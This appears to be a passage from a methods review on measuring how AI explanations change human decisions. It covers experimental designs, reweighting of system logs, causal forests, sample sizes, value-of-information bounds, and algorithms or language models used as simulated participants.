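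$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

Knowing more about the people can narrow this range, but collecting more decisions of the same kind won't. Suppose the experimenter could divide the people beforehand into two equally large groups. In one, the share choosing yes rises from 10% to 20%, and in the other from 90% to 100%. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%. But between 10% and 20% of the first group switched to yes, and exactly 10% of the second did, so the overall share who switched to yes is between 10% and 15%. Inputs that predict the final decision well are therefore useful here even if they don't change the explanation effect.

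### Asking for a first opinion

Many experimenters try to observe switching directly by asking for a decision, showing the AI's output, and asking again. *More Isn't Always Better* describes this design, called the judge-advisor system, as widely used in research on AI-assisted decisions.

People in such an experiment may change their decision for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since they also reconsider when they get a second look or see the AI's answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the screen showed only a message that no advice was available for some financial decisions, and participants could still change their first choice. The rate of switching on those tasks could serve as a baseline for second thoughts. To isolate the explanation's effect, the experimenter also needs a randomly assigned group who see the recommendation alone.

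The more serious difficulty is that asking for a first opinion can change the final one. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for the eight who had to record a diagnosis before seeing it.

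The researchers also looked for a jump in diagnoses at the 60% threshold, where the flag appears. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 for those who answered before seeing it. Part of the jump in each group probably has another cause. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and 47 of those changes added a finding that the AI had flagged. That is about 4% of the flagged findings, too few to account for an 11-point jump unless the changes clustered near the threshold. Still, the difference between the groups is large, and a response model fitted only to the radiologists who answered first would predict that the AI has little effect.

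Other evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment with lay participants that found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, and another that found no difference. Himmelstein and Budescu, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, say past research found clear differences in final beliefs between people who had to state a first opinion and people who didn't. Spillner and colleagues point out that recording a first choice forces people to make one when they otherwise might not have.

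The largest test of asking people the same question twice comes from political surveys. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported from six studies that asking before and after the treatment gives much more precise estimates with little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found some bias. Asking twice shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%) but cut the standard errors by about half. Asking other questions in between made little difference.

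Whether this is a good trade depends on the size of the effect. Let $\tau$ be the true effect and $\sigma$ the standard error when people answer only once. Asking twice gives the smaller expected squared error when

$$(0.2\,\tau)^2 + (0.5\,\sigma)^2 < \sigma^2$$

which holds for effects of up to about 4.3 standard errors. With 400 people in each condition and about half choosing yes, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so asking twice is better for effects below about 15 points. If the shrinkage is as large as the radiologists' figures suggest, at a little over half, the limit falls to about 6 points. And political attitudes aren't decisions made with an AI, so it is hard to know which figure to use.

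A sensible compromise is to ask a random subset of participants for a first opinion. Comparing those opinions with the same people's final decisions shows who switches. The other participants' decisions show what the explanation does in normal use, and the difference between the two groups' final decisions shows how much asking for a first opinion changes what people decide. If the finished system will ask users for a first opinion, the experiment should ask everyone.

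### Using logs from a working system

A company with a running system may already have millions of recorded decisions. But if the system selected when to show an explanation, comparing decisions with and without one can get the direction of the explanation's effect wrong.

Suppose there are 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. People get 90% of the easy cases right with or without an explanation. On the hard cases, they get 40% right without one and 60% right with one, so showing explanations on every case would raise overall accuracy by 10 percentage points. The system shows an explanation on 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones.

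| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with explanation | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 66 of 100 |
| Correct without explanation | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| With explanation, reweighted | 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 | 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60 | 150 of 200 |
| Without explanation, reweighted | 72 ÷ 0.8 = 90 | 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 | 130 of 200 |

The raw log suggests that explanations lower accuracy from 80% to 66%, only because they appear mostly on hard cases. Reweighting divides each correct decision by the probability that the system would show what it showed. A decision with a 20% chance of appearing in the log counts five times, to stand in for the four similar decisions that went the other way. The reweighted figures are 75% and 65%, which recovers the true effect. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the general formula, here in adapted notation:

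$$\tau(x) = E\left[\,a\left(\frac{t}{\pi(x)} - \frac{1-t}{1-\pi(x)}\right) \Big|\; x\right]$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the person made the choice of interest and 0 otherwise, $t$ is 1 if the system showed the explanation and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability of showing it for case $x$.

The method needs the true display probabilities, and it fails if the system always or never shows an explanation for some kind of case. It also becomes unreliable when a probability is very small, because a single decision made after seeing an explanation that had a 1% chance of being shown counts a hundred times. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) presents a way to learn from such logs that accounts for this extra variance.

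Fitting an ordinary response model to the log avoids the large weights. However, *Three Methods for Training on Bandit Feedback* (2019) explains that a model too simple for the data will fit the options the system showed often and sacrifice accuracy on the rare ones. A designer who uses such a model to compare all the options will therefore be relying on its least accurate predictions for the rare ones.

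Spotify built a system that collects suitable logs. Its home page arranges music into rows, each with a short explanation of the recommendation. In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018) chose the rows and explanations with a contextual bandit, a program that usually shows what it expects to work best and sometimes tries something else. The system predicts the response to any combination of item, explanation and context, according to Spotify's patent for it, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*. These responses are clicks and listening, though, and measuring the explanation's own effect requires showing the same music with different explanations.

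### Effects that differ between people

The average effect among people and cases with given characteristics is called the conditional average treatment effect in statistics and uplift in marketing. The explanation effect defined earlier is this quantity for a given $x$ and $u$, as long as $u$ contains only information known before the explanation appears.

One way to estimate an explanation's effect is to fit one response model to people who saw the explanation and another to people who saw the alternative, then subtract the predictions. This is simple, but each model is fitted to predict decisions rather than the effect. Both may mainly capture what makes a case easy or hard and miss a smaller pattern in the effect, and their errors don't cancel in the subtraction.

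Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the causal forest, a method that looks directly for differences in the effect. It is made of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the participants into groups. Each split is meant to separate people whom the explanation affects a lot from people whom it affects little, whereas an ordinary tree separates people who say yes from people who say no. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a causal forest of 3,000 trees, built on random samples of data from a field experiment that encouraged students to renew their financial aid. To estimate the effect for one student, the forest compares students who got the nudge with students who didn't, giving more weight to those whom the trees often put in the same group as that student.

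Wager and Athey proved that the method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. They also found that it detected differences better than matching each person with their nearest neighbours, especially when many of the recorded traits were irrelevant. This is usually the case in studies of explanations, where researchers may record a dozen traits without knowing which ones matter.

Examples of causal forests in neighbouring fields are easy to find. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, teaches the method with an experiment on how the word "welfare" affects public opinion. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) lists several applications, including a 2024 study of how consumers interact with digital expert advice. Uses on AI explanations seem to be rare, probably because most experiments on explanations are too small to detect differences between groups.

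### Splitting the data and choosing what to beat

A held-out test supports claims only about the kinds of new cases it includes. A random split of decisions can put the same patient, person and explanation in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorizing them.

| Hold out | A good score then covers | Keep on the same side of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | New cases of the same kind | Every explanation and near-copy of a case |
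| Explanation sources | Explanations from a new model or method | Everything that source produced |
| People | New readers | All of a person's decisions |
| Tasks | A different kind of decision | All data from a task |

Li and colleagues used half of each person's decisions for fitting and the other half for testing, so their scores are for people whose other decisions were used to fit the model. This suits a system with returning users but not one for new users. Shu and colleagues split their material by text, keeping each human text in the same stage of the project as the AI's rewrite of it. But the same volunteers could appear on both sides of the split, and the same three language models wrote all the hints. Separate tests are needed to find out whether predictions transfer to new people and new sources.

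Two comparisons should accompany every score. The first is with a model that has the same inputs except the explanation, and it shows whether the explanation improves predictions of the final decision. This comparison can mislead when the explanations come from the cases themselves. A hint such as "look for em dashes" reveals something about the text that the response model can use, so it may improve predictions even if readers ignore it. The second comparison is with a prediction of no effect. It avoids this problem because it tests predicted differences between explanations of the same case.

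For the second comparison, Shu and colleagues also checked whether their model could pick, for each held-out text, the set of hints with which more people had answered correctly. It scored 64.1%, counting each tie as half a point, compared with 50% for guessing. On texts where the observed gap was at least 25 percentage points, it scored 72.4%. They also report that the errors in the predicted differences averaged almost zero. This is a weak check, because which set of hints counts as the first is arbitrary, and a model that always predicted no difference would probably pass too.

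A better check is whether the predicted differences are calibrated. The analyst collects all pairs of explanations for which the model predicts a gap of about 20 points and checks whether the observed gaps average about 20. If they average near 10, the model overestimates the gaps, and a designer could correct for this. *Honesty in Causal Forests* lists a 2024 method by Leng and Dimmery for correcting effects estimated from randomised experiments in this way.

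### How many decisions are enough

When only a few people see each explanation, chance alone produces large gaps between explanations. Suppose two explanations have the same effect, so that each reader has a 50% chance of saying yes with either one. If four people see each explanation, their eight answers can come out in 256 equally likely ways.

| Gap between the two groups | Number of ways | Probability |
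|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 27.3% |
| 25 points | 112 | 43.8% |
| 50 points | 56 | 21.9% |
| 75 points | 16 | 6.3% |
| 100 points | 2 | 0.8% |

The average gap is 27 points, as in the earlier coin-toss example, and 29% of the time the groups differ by 50 points or more. If the true rate is 30% or 70%, the average gap is still about 25 points. The gaps Shu and colleagues observed also averaged 25 points, so most of that could be noise. It can't all be noise, because their model predicted the gaps better than chance.

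Averaging over many pairs reduces the error. The gap for one pair has a standard error of about 35 points, but the average gap over 100 separate pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Researchers can therefore check the calibration of a model's predictions even when no single pair provides much information.

Measuring one explanation's effect takes far more decisions. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, which requires

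$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

decisions in each condition. For an effect that raises yes answers from 50% to 60%, $n$ is about 385. A 20-point effect needs about 90 and a 5-point effect about 1,560. With four decisions in each condition, the effect would have to be close to 100 points.

These figures apply when every decision comes from a different person. If each person makes $m$ decisions in the same condition, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is $\rho$, the test needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many decisions. With 30 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 2.45, so the test needs about 940 decisions from 32 people instead of 385 decisions. Shu and colleagues accounted for repeated decisions in their final experiment by using a statistical model with a separate baseline for each person and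 each text.

An experimenter with a fixed budget must choose between testing many explanations and collecting many decisions about each. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions, which would have covered only 55 explanations if each had needed 385. That is too few for a model to learn what makes hints work in general, so it is reasonable to collect fewer decisions about each explanation when fitting a model. A designer would do better to save part of the budget for testing the model on a few dozen new explanations, showing each one to several hundred people and the same cases without the explanation to as many others.

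## Screening explanations before any person has seen them

Detecting a 10-point explanation effect takes about 385 decisions in each condition. A designer with 50 candidate explanations would need more than 19,000 decisions to test them all, and most candidates would probably have little effect. So it makes sense to look for an easier way to discard the worst ones before testing the rest.

Three methods need no human responses to the explanation. A designer can calculate how much the explanation would tell an ideal decision-maker, train an algorithm on what a participant would see, or ask a language model to answer in the participant's place. The calculation and the trained algorithm measure how far an explanation could improve decisions. Only the language model produces choices to compare with a person's, so only it can estimate the explanation effect.

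### The value of information

Imagine a decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information, and who always makes the choice with the best expected score. Guo and colleagues define this decision-maker's expected score with information $V$ as

$$R_V = E_v\Big[\max_a\, E\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big]$$

where $v$ is the particular information in a case, $s$ is the truth and $u(a,s)$ is the score for choosing $a$. If only accuracy matters, $u$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Without any information, the decision-maker has to make the same choice every time and scores $R_\varnothing$. The value of the information is $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

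This may seem to conflict with the proof that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who has seen the case and the AI's output. The calculation gets around the problem by withholding the case. The ideal decision-maker sees the explanation alone, or sees it next to the decision that a person made without it. That decision, $h$, stands in for whatever the person managed to get out of the case. What the explanation $e$ adds to it is

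$$R_{h,e} - R_h$$

Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have diabetes. Without an explanation, people judge 80 of the 100 correctly, miss 10 patients with diabetes and wrongly diagnose 10 without it. Explanation A highlights HbA1c for some patients and age for the rest. Reading an HbA1c highlight as "yes" and an age highlight as "no" gives the right answer for 75 patients, but the 25 errors include all 20 patients whom people misjudge without an explanation. Explanation B is a warning that appears for only 20 patients, all of whom have diabetes, including the 10 whom people miss.

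| What the ideal decision-maker sees | Correct, out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – |
| Explanation A | 75 | +25 over nothing |
| Explanation B | 70 | +20 over nothing |
| People's decisions | 80 | +30 over nothing |
| People's decisions and A | 80 | 0 over people's decisions |
| People's decisions and B | 90 | +10 over people's decisions |

Given both B and the person's decisions, the ideal decision-maker says yes to the 20 patients with a warning and otherwise agrees with the person. The only errors left are the 10 wrong diagnoses. A contains more information than B, but people already have all of A's information, so a designer who ranked explanations by information alone would wrongly pick A.

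The information in the case limits how much any explanation can help. If an ideal decision-maker who saw all six entries would be right about 95 patients, no explanation can raise people's accuracy by more than 15 points. If the ideal decision-maker would be right about only 82, the most an explanation could add is 2 points, and the designer could give up on explanations for this task before writing any. None of the other screening methods can rule anything out this firmly. But the limit applies to the task as a whole, so it can't separate good explanations from bad ones.

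The limit also assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond what is recorded, but a doctor, for example, can also see the patient. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether an ideal decision-maker would score higher with both the recorded case and people's decisions than with the case alone. If so, people know something relevant that isn't in the record, and the higher score is the right limit.

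There is no similar limit on harm, or on how many decisions change. If people already do as well as the case allows, an explanation can't help them, but it can still lead them to wrong answers. So a value of information near zero is no reason to expect the explanation to have almost no effect.

The calculation is harder for text and images. No two hotel reviews are the same, so a decision-maker who had memorised the data would always be right. Guo and colleagues therefore sort similar cases and similar explanations into clusters. They use half of the data to learn how often each outcome occurs in each cluster, and they reject any clustering that does noticeably better on that half than on the other. The answer then depends partly on the clusters, because the calculation treats two explanations in the same cluster as identical, even if people would read them quite differently.

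### Would it have predicted past results?

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two experiments that other researchers had already run. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, with help from an AI.

On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured at most about a fifth of the information in the text. Heatmaps and similar examples each provided between 26% and 39% of what people were missing. In the experiment, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points and examples by 8, compared with the AI's label alone.

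On the book and beer reviews, nearly every explanation added almost no information to people's own decisions, and the measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. The exception, an explanation of the AI's preferred label for book reviews, added some information but raised accuracy by only 1 point. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method, applied beforehand, would have predicted that explanations would not help on this task.

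That seems right, but it's modest evidence for the method, because there were only two tasks and the researchers knew the results when they did the calculation. A forecast of "little effect on accuracy" is also a safe one, since Haag's meta-analysis found an average effect close to zero. A more convincing test would be to publish forecasts for a dozen new tasks before running the experiments.

Discarding every explanation that carries no information can remove some that improve decisions. In the hotel review task, heatmaps that shaded words at random raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10). Random shading adds no information about a review, so a strict screen would have rejected these heatmaps. Accuracy probably rose because the heatmaps made people more likely to follow the AI, which was right much more often than they were. Guo and colleagues allow for this kind of result, noting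 that an explanation can help people use information in the case without containing any itself.

The calculation also needs some human data, because measuring what an explanation adds requires decisions people made without it. The same set of decisions can be used for every candidate explanation, so the designer in the earlier example would need a few hundred or a few thousand decisions instead of 19,000.

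### Training an algorithm in the participant's place

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the ideal decision-maker with an ordinary machine-learning model, which they call an agent. In their method, SimEvals, the researcher first builds a dataset in which each entry pairs exactly what a participant would see with the correct answer to the question they would face. The researcher then trains the agent to give the correct answers and tests it on new entries. Repeating this with each kind of explanation, and with none, shows which kinds contain information that an algorithm can use.

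Chen and colleagues tried this on three questions about an AI model: what it would output (forward simulation), whether the output would rise if a given feature increased, and whether the training data contained a particular error, in which someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. The explanations included LIME and SHAP scores, rules called Anchors, and the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two questions, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 online workers per condition.

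| Question | Explanation | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the AI's output be? | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Would the output rise with this feature? | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Does the training data contain the error? | None (AI's output only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |
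| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

When one explanation helped the agent far more than another, it also helped people more. LIME was the best choice for the question about raising a feature but a poor one for finding the data error, so a designer who picked the most popular method for both would have been wrong at least once. The agents' results correctly showed how LIME would do in both cases.

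LIME succeeded because the weight on a feature in its simple model shows almost directly whether raising the feature would raise the output, whereas a SHAP score concerns only the feature's present value. The agent reached 92.9% with LIME after only four training examples, so it had very little to work out.

Small differences between agents didn't carry over to people. SHAP raised the agent's accuracy on the same question by 4.6 points, but people with SHAP did 7 points worse than people without it. With groups of 20, that 7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues warn against giving small gaps much weight and against using an agent's accuracy to forecast people's. Even when LIME scores almost revealed the answer, people were right only 69% of the time. Their accuracy also varied more with LIME than with the other explanations, which the researchers attribute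 to many people learning to use the scores while others never did.

Agents can also help researchers choose how many data points to show. The agent detected the data error 63% of the time when given SHAP scores for one data point, 84% for ten and nearly 100% for a hundred. Showing participants one point at a time would therefore have wasted their time. The researchers instead showed them 1,000 points as a scatter plot.

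All three questions are about the AI, though, so an explanation of it is the natural place to look for the answers. Participants also practised on 15 examples and learned whether they were right, much as the agent did. When people make their own decisions about a patient or a loan, most of the information is in the case itself, and they often get no feedback.

### Fraud analysts and their simulated replacements

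Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on a real decision in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. In an earlier experiment, professional analysts had reviewed online purchases for fraud. They saw 112 details of each transaction, a fraud model's score and, in some conditions, the six features with the most weight in that score. The researchers trained an agent on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 that analysts had reviewed with a given explanation. The table gives the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

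| Shown with the transaction and the score | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution | 7.1% | 10.0% |

None of the differences between explanations was statistically significant for the agents or the analysts, and none of the explanations did significantly better than the score alone. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as initial evidence for the method. The evidence is weak, since two sets of noisy results can easily both lack significant differences. For example, the 90% interval for the agent without an explanation runs from 4.7% to 12.7%. The point estimates don't match especially well either. LIME came last for both groups, but the analysts did best without an explanation, while the agents did better with TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP than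 without one.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the agents to gain nothing here. A perfect agent, like the ideal reasoner, would not need the explanation because it already has the transaction and the score. An agent trained on 1,000 transactions is far from perfect, so an explanation could still help it learn. But that gain would measure how much help the algorithm needs, and people may need help with something else.

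Martin and colleagues also checked whether the agent was just copying the fraud model's score. The agent lost less revenue than the fraud model, so it must have used other information as well. But the agent also lost less when it had no explanation (9.7%, compared with 13.3% for the fraud model), so the extra information may have come from the transaction details.

On individual transactions, the agents predicted analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score, which was already on the analysts' screens. Given one transaction that an analyst called fraud and one that the analyst called legitimate, the agents gave the fraud one a higher probability between 68% and 73% of the time, depending on the explanation. The fraud model's score was higher for the fraud one between 70% and 73% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

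Training would not make the agents better at predicting human decisions, because they learned from the correct answers and never saw a human decision. They are particularly bad at detecting overreliance. A person may believe a confident rationale that a well-trained agent has learned to discount because it often accompanies wrong answers. People also often skip the explanation altogether, while an agent can read all 112 details every time.

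SimEvals are therefore best for finding explanations that lack the information a task requires, when people can't get that information elsewhere. Such explanations may still change decisions, as the random heatmaps did, but they won't help anyone work out the answer. The method may also show when part of the screen is redundant. With TreeInterpreter, the agent did almost as well when it saw only the score and the explanation (7.2%) as when it saw the full transaction (7.1%), so analysts might be able to review six details instead of 112. Interviews with the analysts gave mixed support for this idea, and Martin and colleagues say it would need a user study.

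### Language models as simulated participants

A language model can act as a simulated participant, answering in place of a person. The designer describes the task, shows the model the case and the explanation, perhaps describes the person it should imitate, and asks it to choose. By comparing its answers with and without the explanation, the designer can predict the explanation's effect within minutes.

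Language models may be able to stand in for people at this stage because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about how people reason and what persuades them. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, cite two successes. Argyle and others (2022) found that models given demographic descriptions could approximate how subgroups of the population answered surveys. Park and others (2026) built simulated people from interviews with real ones, and these reproduced some of the survey answers and experimental outcomes.

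Screening explanations this way is also cheap. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7 to compare concept-based explanations, which describe an AI's output in terms of broader ideas that the AI seems to represent internally. For example, an AI that predicts people's occupations from short biographies might have a concept that responds to words about teeth and dentistry. There are several mathematical ways to extract such concepts, and comparing them all with human participants would be very expensive.

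Each simulated experiment was a forward simulation with three phases. GPT-4o-mini read a description of the task, sometimes with a summary of the concepts that mattered for each class. In most versions, it then studied examples of the AI's outputs, with or without an explanation of each. Finally, it guessed the AI's outputs for new texts without seeing explanations, which could have given away the answers. An extraction method scored better if its explanations led to more correct guesses.

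One method, non-negative matrix factorization, ranked first with GPT-4o-mini and with two Gemini models. Two other methods ranked below or close to no explanation. This consistency is encouraging, but it shows only that the three language models produce similar rankings. *ConSim* cites a 2024 study by De Bona and others in which simulated participants tended to reach the same conclusions as human ones, but also says there is no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order.

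### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In *ConSim*, explanations made no detectable difference to the simulator's guesses when the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon". They helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used four open models with up to 15 billion parameters to investigate why.

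A capable language model can work out the occupation from a biography. Since the AI usually gets the occupation right too, the simulator can guess the AI's output without learning anything about the AI. To make this harder, the researchers chose test cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true answer would then score 50%. Yet on several datasets the simulators scored above 70% with no explanations and no examples of the AI's outputs. They must have matched at least 40% of the AI's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

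Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators, but the quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 71.2% with each method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the AI generally lowered its score.

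Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because the ranking can then favor explanations that reveal those names. The researchers tested a deliberately useless explanation that only named the predicted class, so that "Class_0" came with the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the AI works, but it beat every real method because the simulator could use it to learn what "Class_0" meant.

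The simulators did make some use of explanations, which helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulator couldn't easily solve the task alone. Larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. But a more capable model won't necessarily rely more on explanations, because it can solve more cases without them.

The same shortcut should affect simulated decisions. If a language model already knows that an HbA1c of 7% points to diabetes, highlighting that entry will hardly change its answer, though it might change the answer of a person who had overlooked the entry. The simulation would then predict almost no effect for an explanation that helps people a lot.

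Language-model judges can also overstate how much an explanation helps people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models the same kind of forward-simulation task. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and guessed its answer to a modified version, such as one about a sports car. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4% to 63.4%. In the full experiment, which also covered explanations from two other models, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger of two language-model judges and about 31 points for the weaker.

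The comparison is inexact because people saw only a subset of the questions and the language models could decline to guess, so some of the models' gain may come from answering more often. Still, a designer who relied on the models would have expected a large benefit that people didn't get. On the questions that people answered, the language-model judge agreed with them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

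People's confidence also rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, even though their accuracy barely changed. Some of their written comments suggest that they focused on a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question. An accuracy score for a simulated participant would not show this.

### Simulated reliance on an AI's answer

The closest test of simulated participants on a reliance decision is Wang and Hu's replication of Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment by Zhou and others. Fifty people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The questions came from five domains, including college mathematics and law, and the wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gives 15 reliance rates. For example, people relied on the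 AI 90.1% of the time for mathematics with strong wording and 7.3% for law with weak wording.

Wang and Hu gave the same questions to several open models. Some models answered freely. For others, the researchers averaged the probabilities of two lettered options over both orders, because order alone changed reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average. The table gives the average error in the 15 rates and in the differences between domains.

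| Source of the prediction | Error in reliance rates, in points | Error in domain differences, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, lettered options | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, lettered options | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Phi 3.5 mini, free answers | 37.8 | 10.3 |
| Phi 3.5 mini, with descriptions of different people | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, free answers | 50.1 | 4.6 |
| Assuming that domains don't differ | – | 4.6 |
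| Expected if 50 new people repeated the experiment | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Mistral Small was the best of the four models with lettered options, but its predictions of the domain differences were still worse than assuming there were none. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model, had the worst reliance rates. It did better than the others on domain differences only because it selected the look-up option every time, which amounts to predicting no differences.

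The two rows for Phi 3.5 mini show that a simulator can get better at predicting decisions while getting worse at predicting changes in them. Asking the model to play people who differed in their familiarity with trivia, whether they checked answers and how they used chat assistants nearly halved the error in its reliance rates, but increased the error in the domain differences from 10.3 to 17.2 points. A designer who tuned the descriptions of these people until the reliance rates looked realistic would have made the predicted differences less accurate.

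Differences between domains were hard to predict because most were small. Only eight of the 30 comparisons were clearly different from zero, and even a repeat of the study with people would be off by 3.5 points on average. The wording of the answer had a far larger effect, with people relying on the AI about 77 points more often after strong wording than after weak wording. Mistral Small predicted the right direction in every domain, but its average difference was only about 32 points. Qwen2.5 72B predicted a difference of 62 points for algebra, which was reasonably close, but less than 2 points for law, where the human difference was 76. A designer who used Qwen to screen wordings for a legal assistant would have concluded that expressing certainty makes no difference.

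Wang and Hu varied expressions of certainty, not full explanations. They tested old models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and no frontier model. Their results are good evidence against using small open models to measure reliance, but they don't show how well a current frontier model would do. There seems to be no published test of this kind with one of the stronger models of 2026.

### Evidence from surveys and customer service

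Researchers have tested newer models on other tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer survey questions as people with given demographic traits. The questions came from a US survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, but none predicted individual answers better than the strongest simple statistical model based on the same traits. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than guessing the most common answer in each person's demographic group.

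The models also exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. In the US survey, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to 67%. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. These results cover only simulated people built from demographic traits, and simulations built from detailed interviews might work better. But a model asked to imitate older users or newcomers to AI would probably show large differences in how an explanation affects them, whether or not those differences exist.

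Simulated customers are also well studied, because developers use them to test AI agents that handle orders and returns. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. They then had people in four countries do the same kind of task. The agent's success rate with Americans differed from its rate with simulated customers by 15.1 points on average across levels of difficulty. The difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

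Part of this error may be an artefact of sorting tasks by how often the simulated customers succeeded in five attempts. Some tasks had no successes only by chance, and people would probably do better on those. The sorting can't easily explain the gap between the dialects, because both groups worked on the same tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a larger comparison, of 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and varied less. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. The simulators tested as judges often rated the agent more favourably than people did. If simulated participants are just as agreeable when they read explanations, they will follow the AI too readily and make persuasive explanations look more effective than they are. The researchers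 still recommend simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons, as long as people check any conclusion about real users.

### How good a screen has to be

A screen can be useful even if it predicts effects inaccurately. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate explanations would improve decisions, and that a simulator keeps 70% of the good ones and 40% of the rest. It keeps 7 good explanations and 36 others. Testing these 43 on 385 people each takes about 16,600 decisions, instead of 38,500 for all 100, not counting the comparison group. Testing 43 chosen at random would require as many decisions but would include only about four good explanations, three fewer than the simulator keeps.

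A designer can find out whether a real simulator does this well only by trying it on explanations that people have already tested. Unpublished results are best, because published ones may be in a language model's training data. As with any response model, the important comparison is between predicted and observed differences for the same case.

Some checks need no new human data. Running the simulator on the cases without any explanation shows how much of its performance comes from solving the task on its own. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators, choosing tasks the simulators can't easily solve without an explanation, and including more cases where the AI is wrong. For forward simulation with hidden class names, they advise adding an explanation that only reveals the names, to test whether the real explanations outperform it.

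A random explanation is another useful check. If randomly shading the hotel reviews doesn't change a simulator's answers at all, the simulator is missing at least one way that explanations affect people.

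## Fitting a statistical model to recorded decisions

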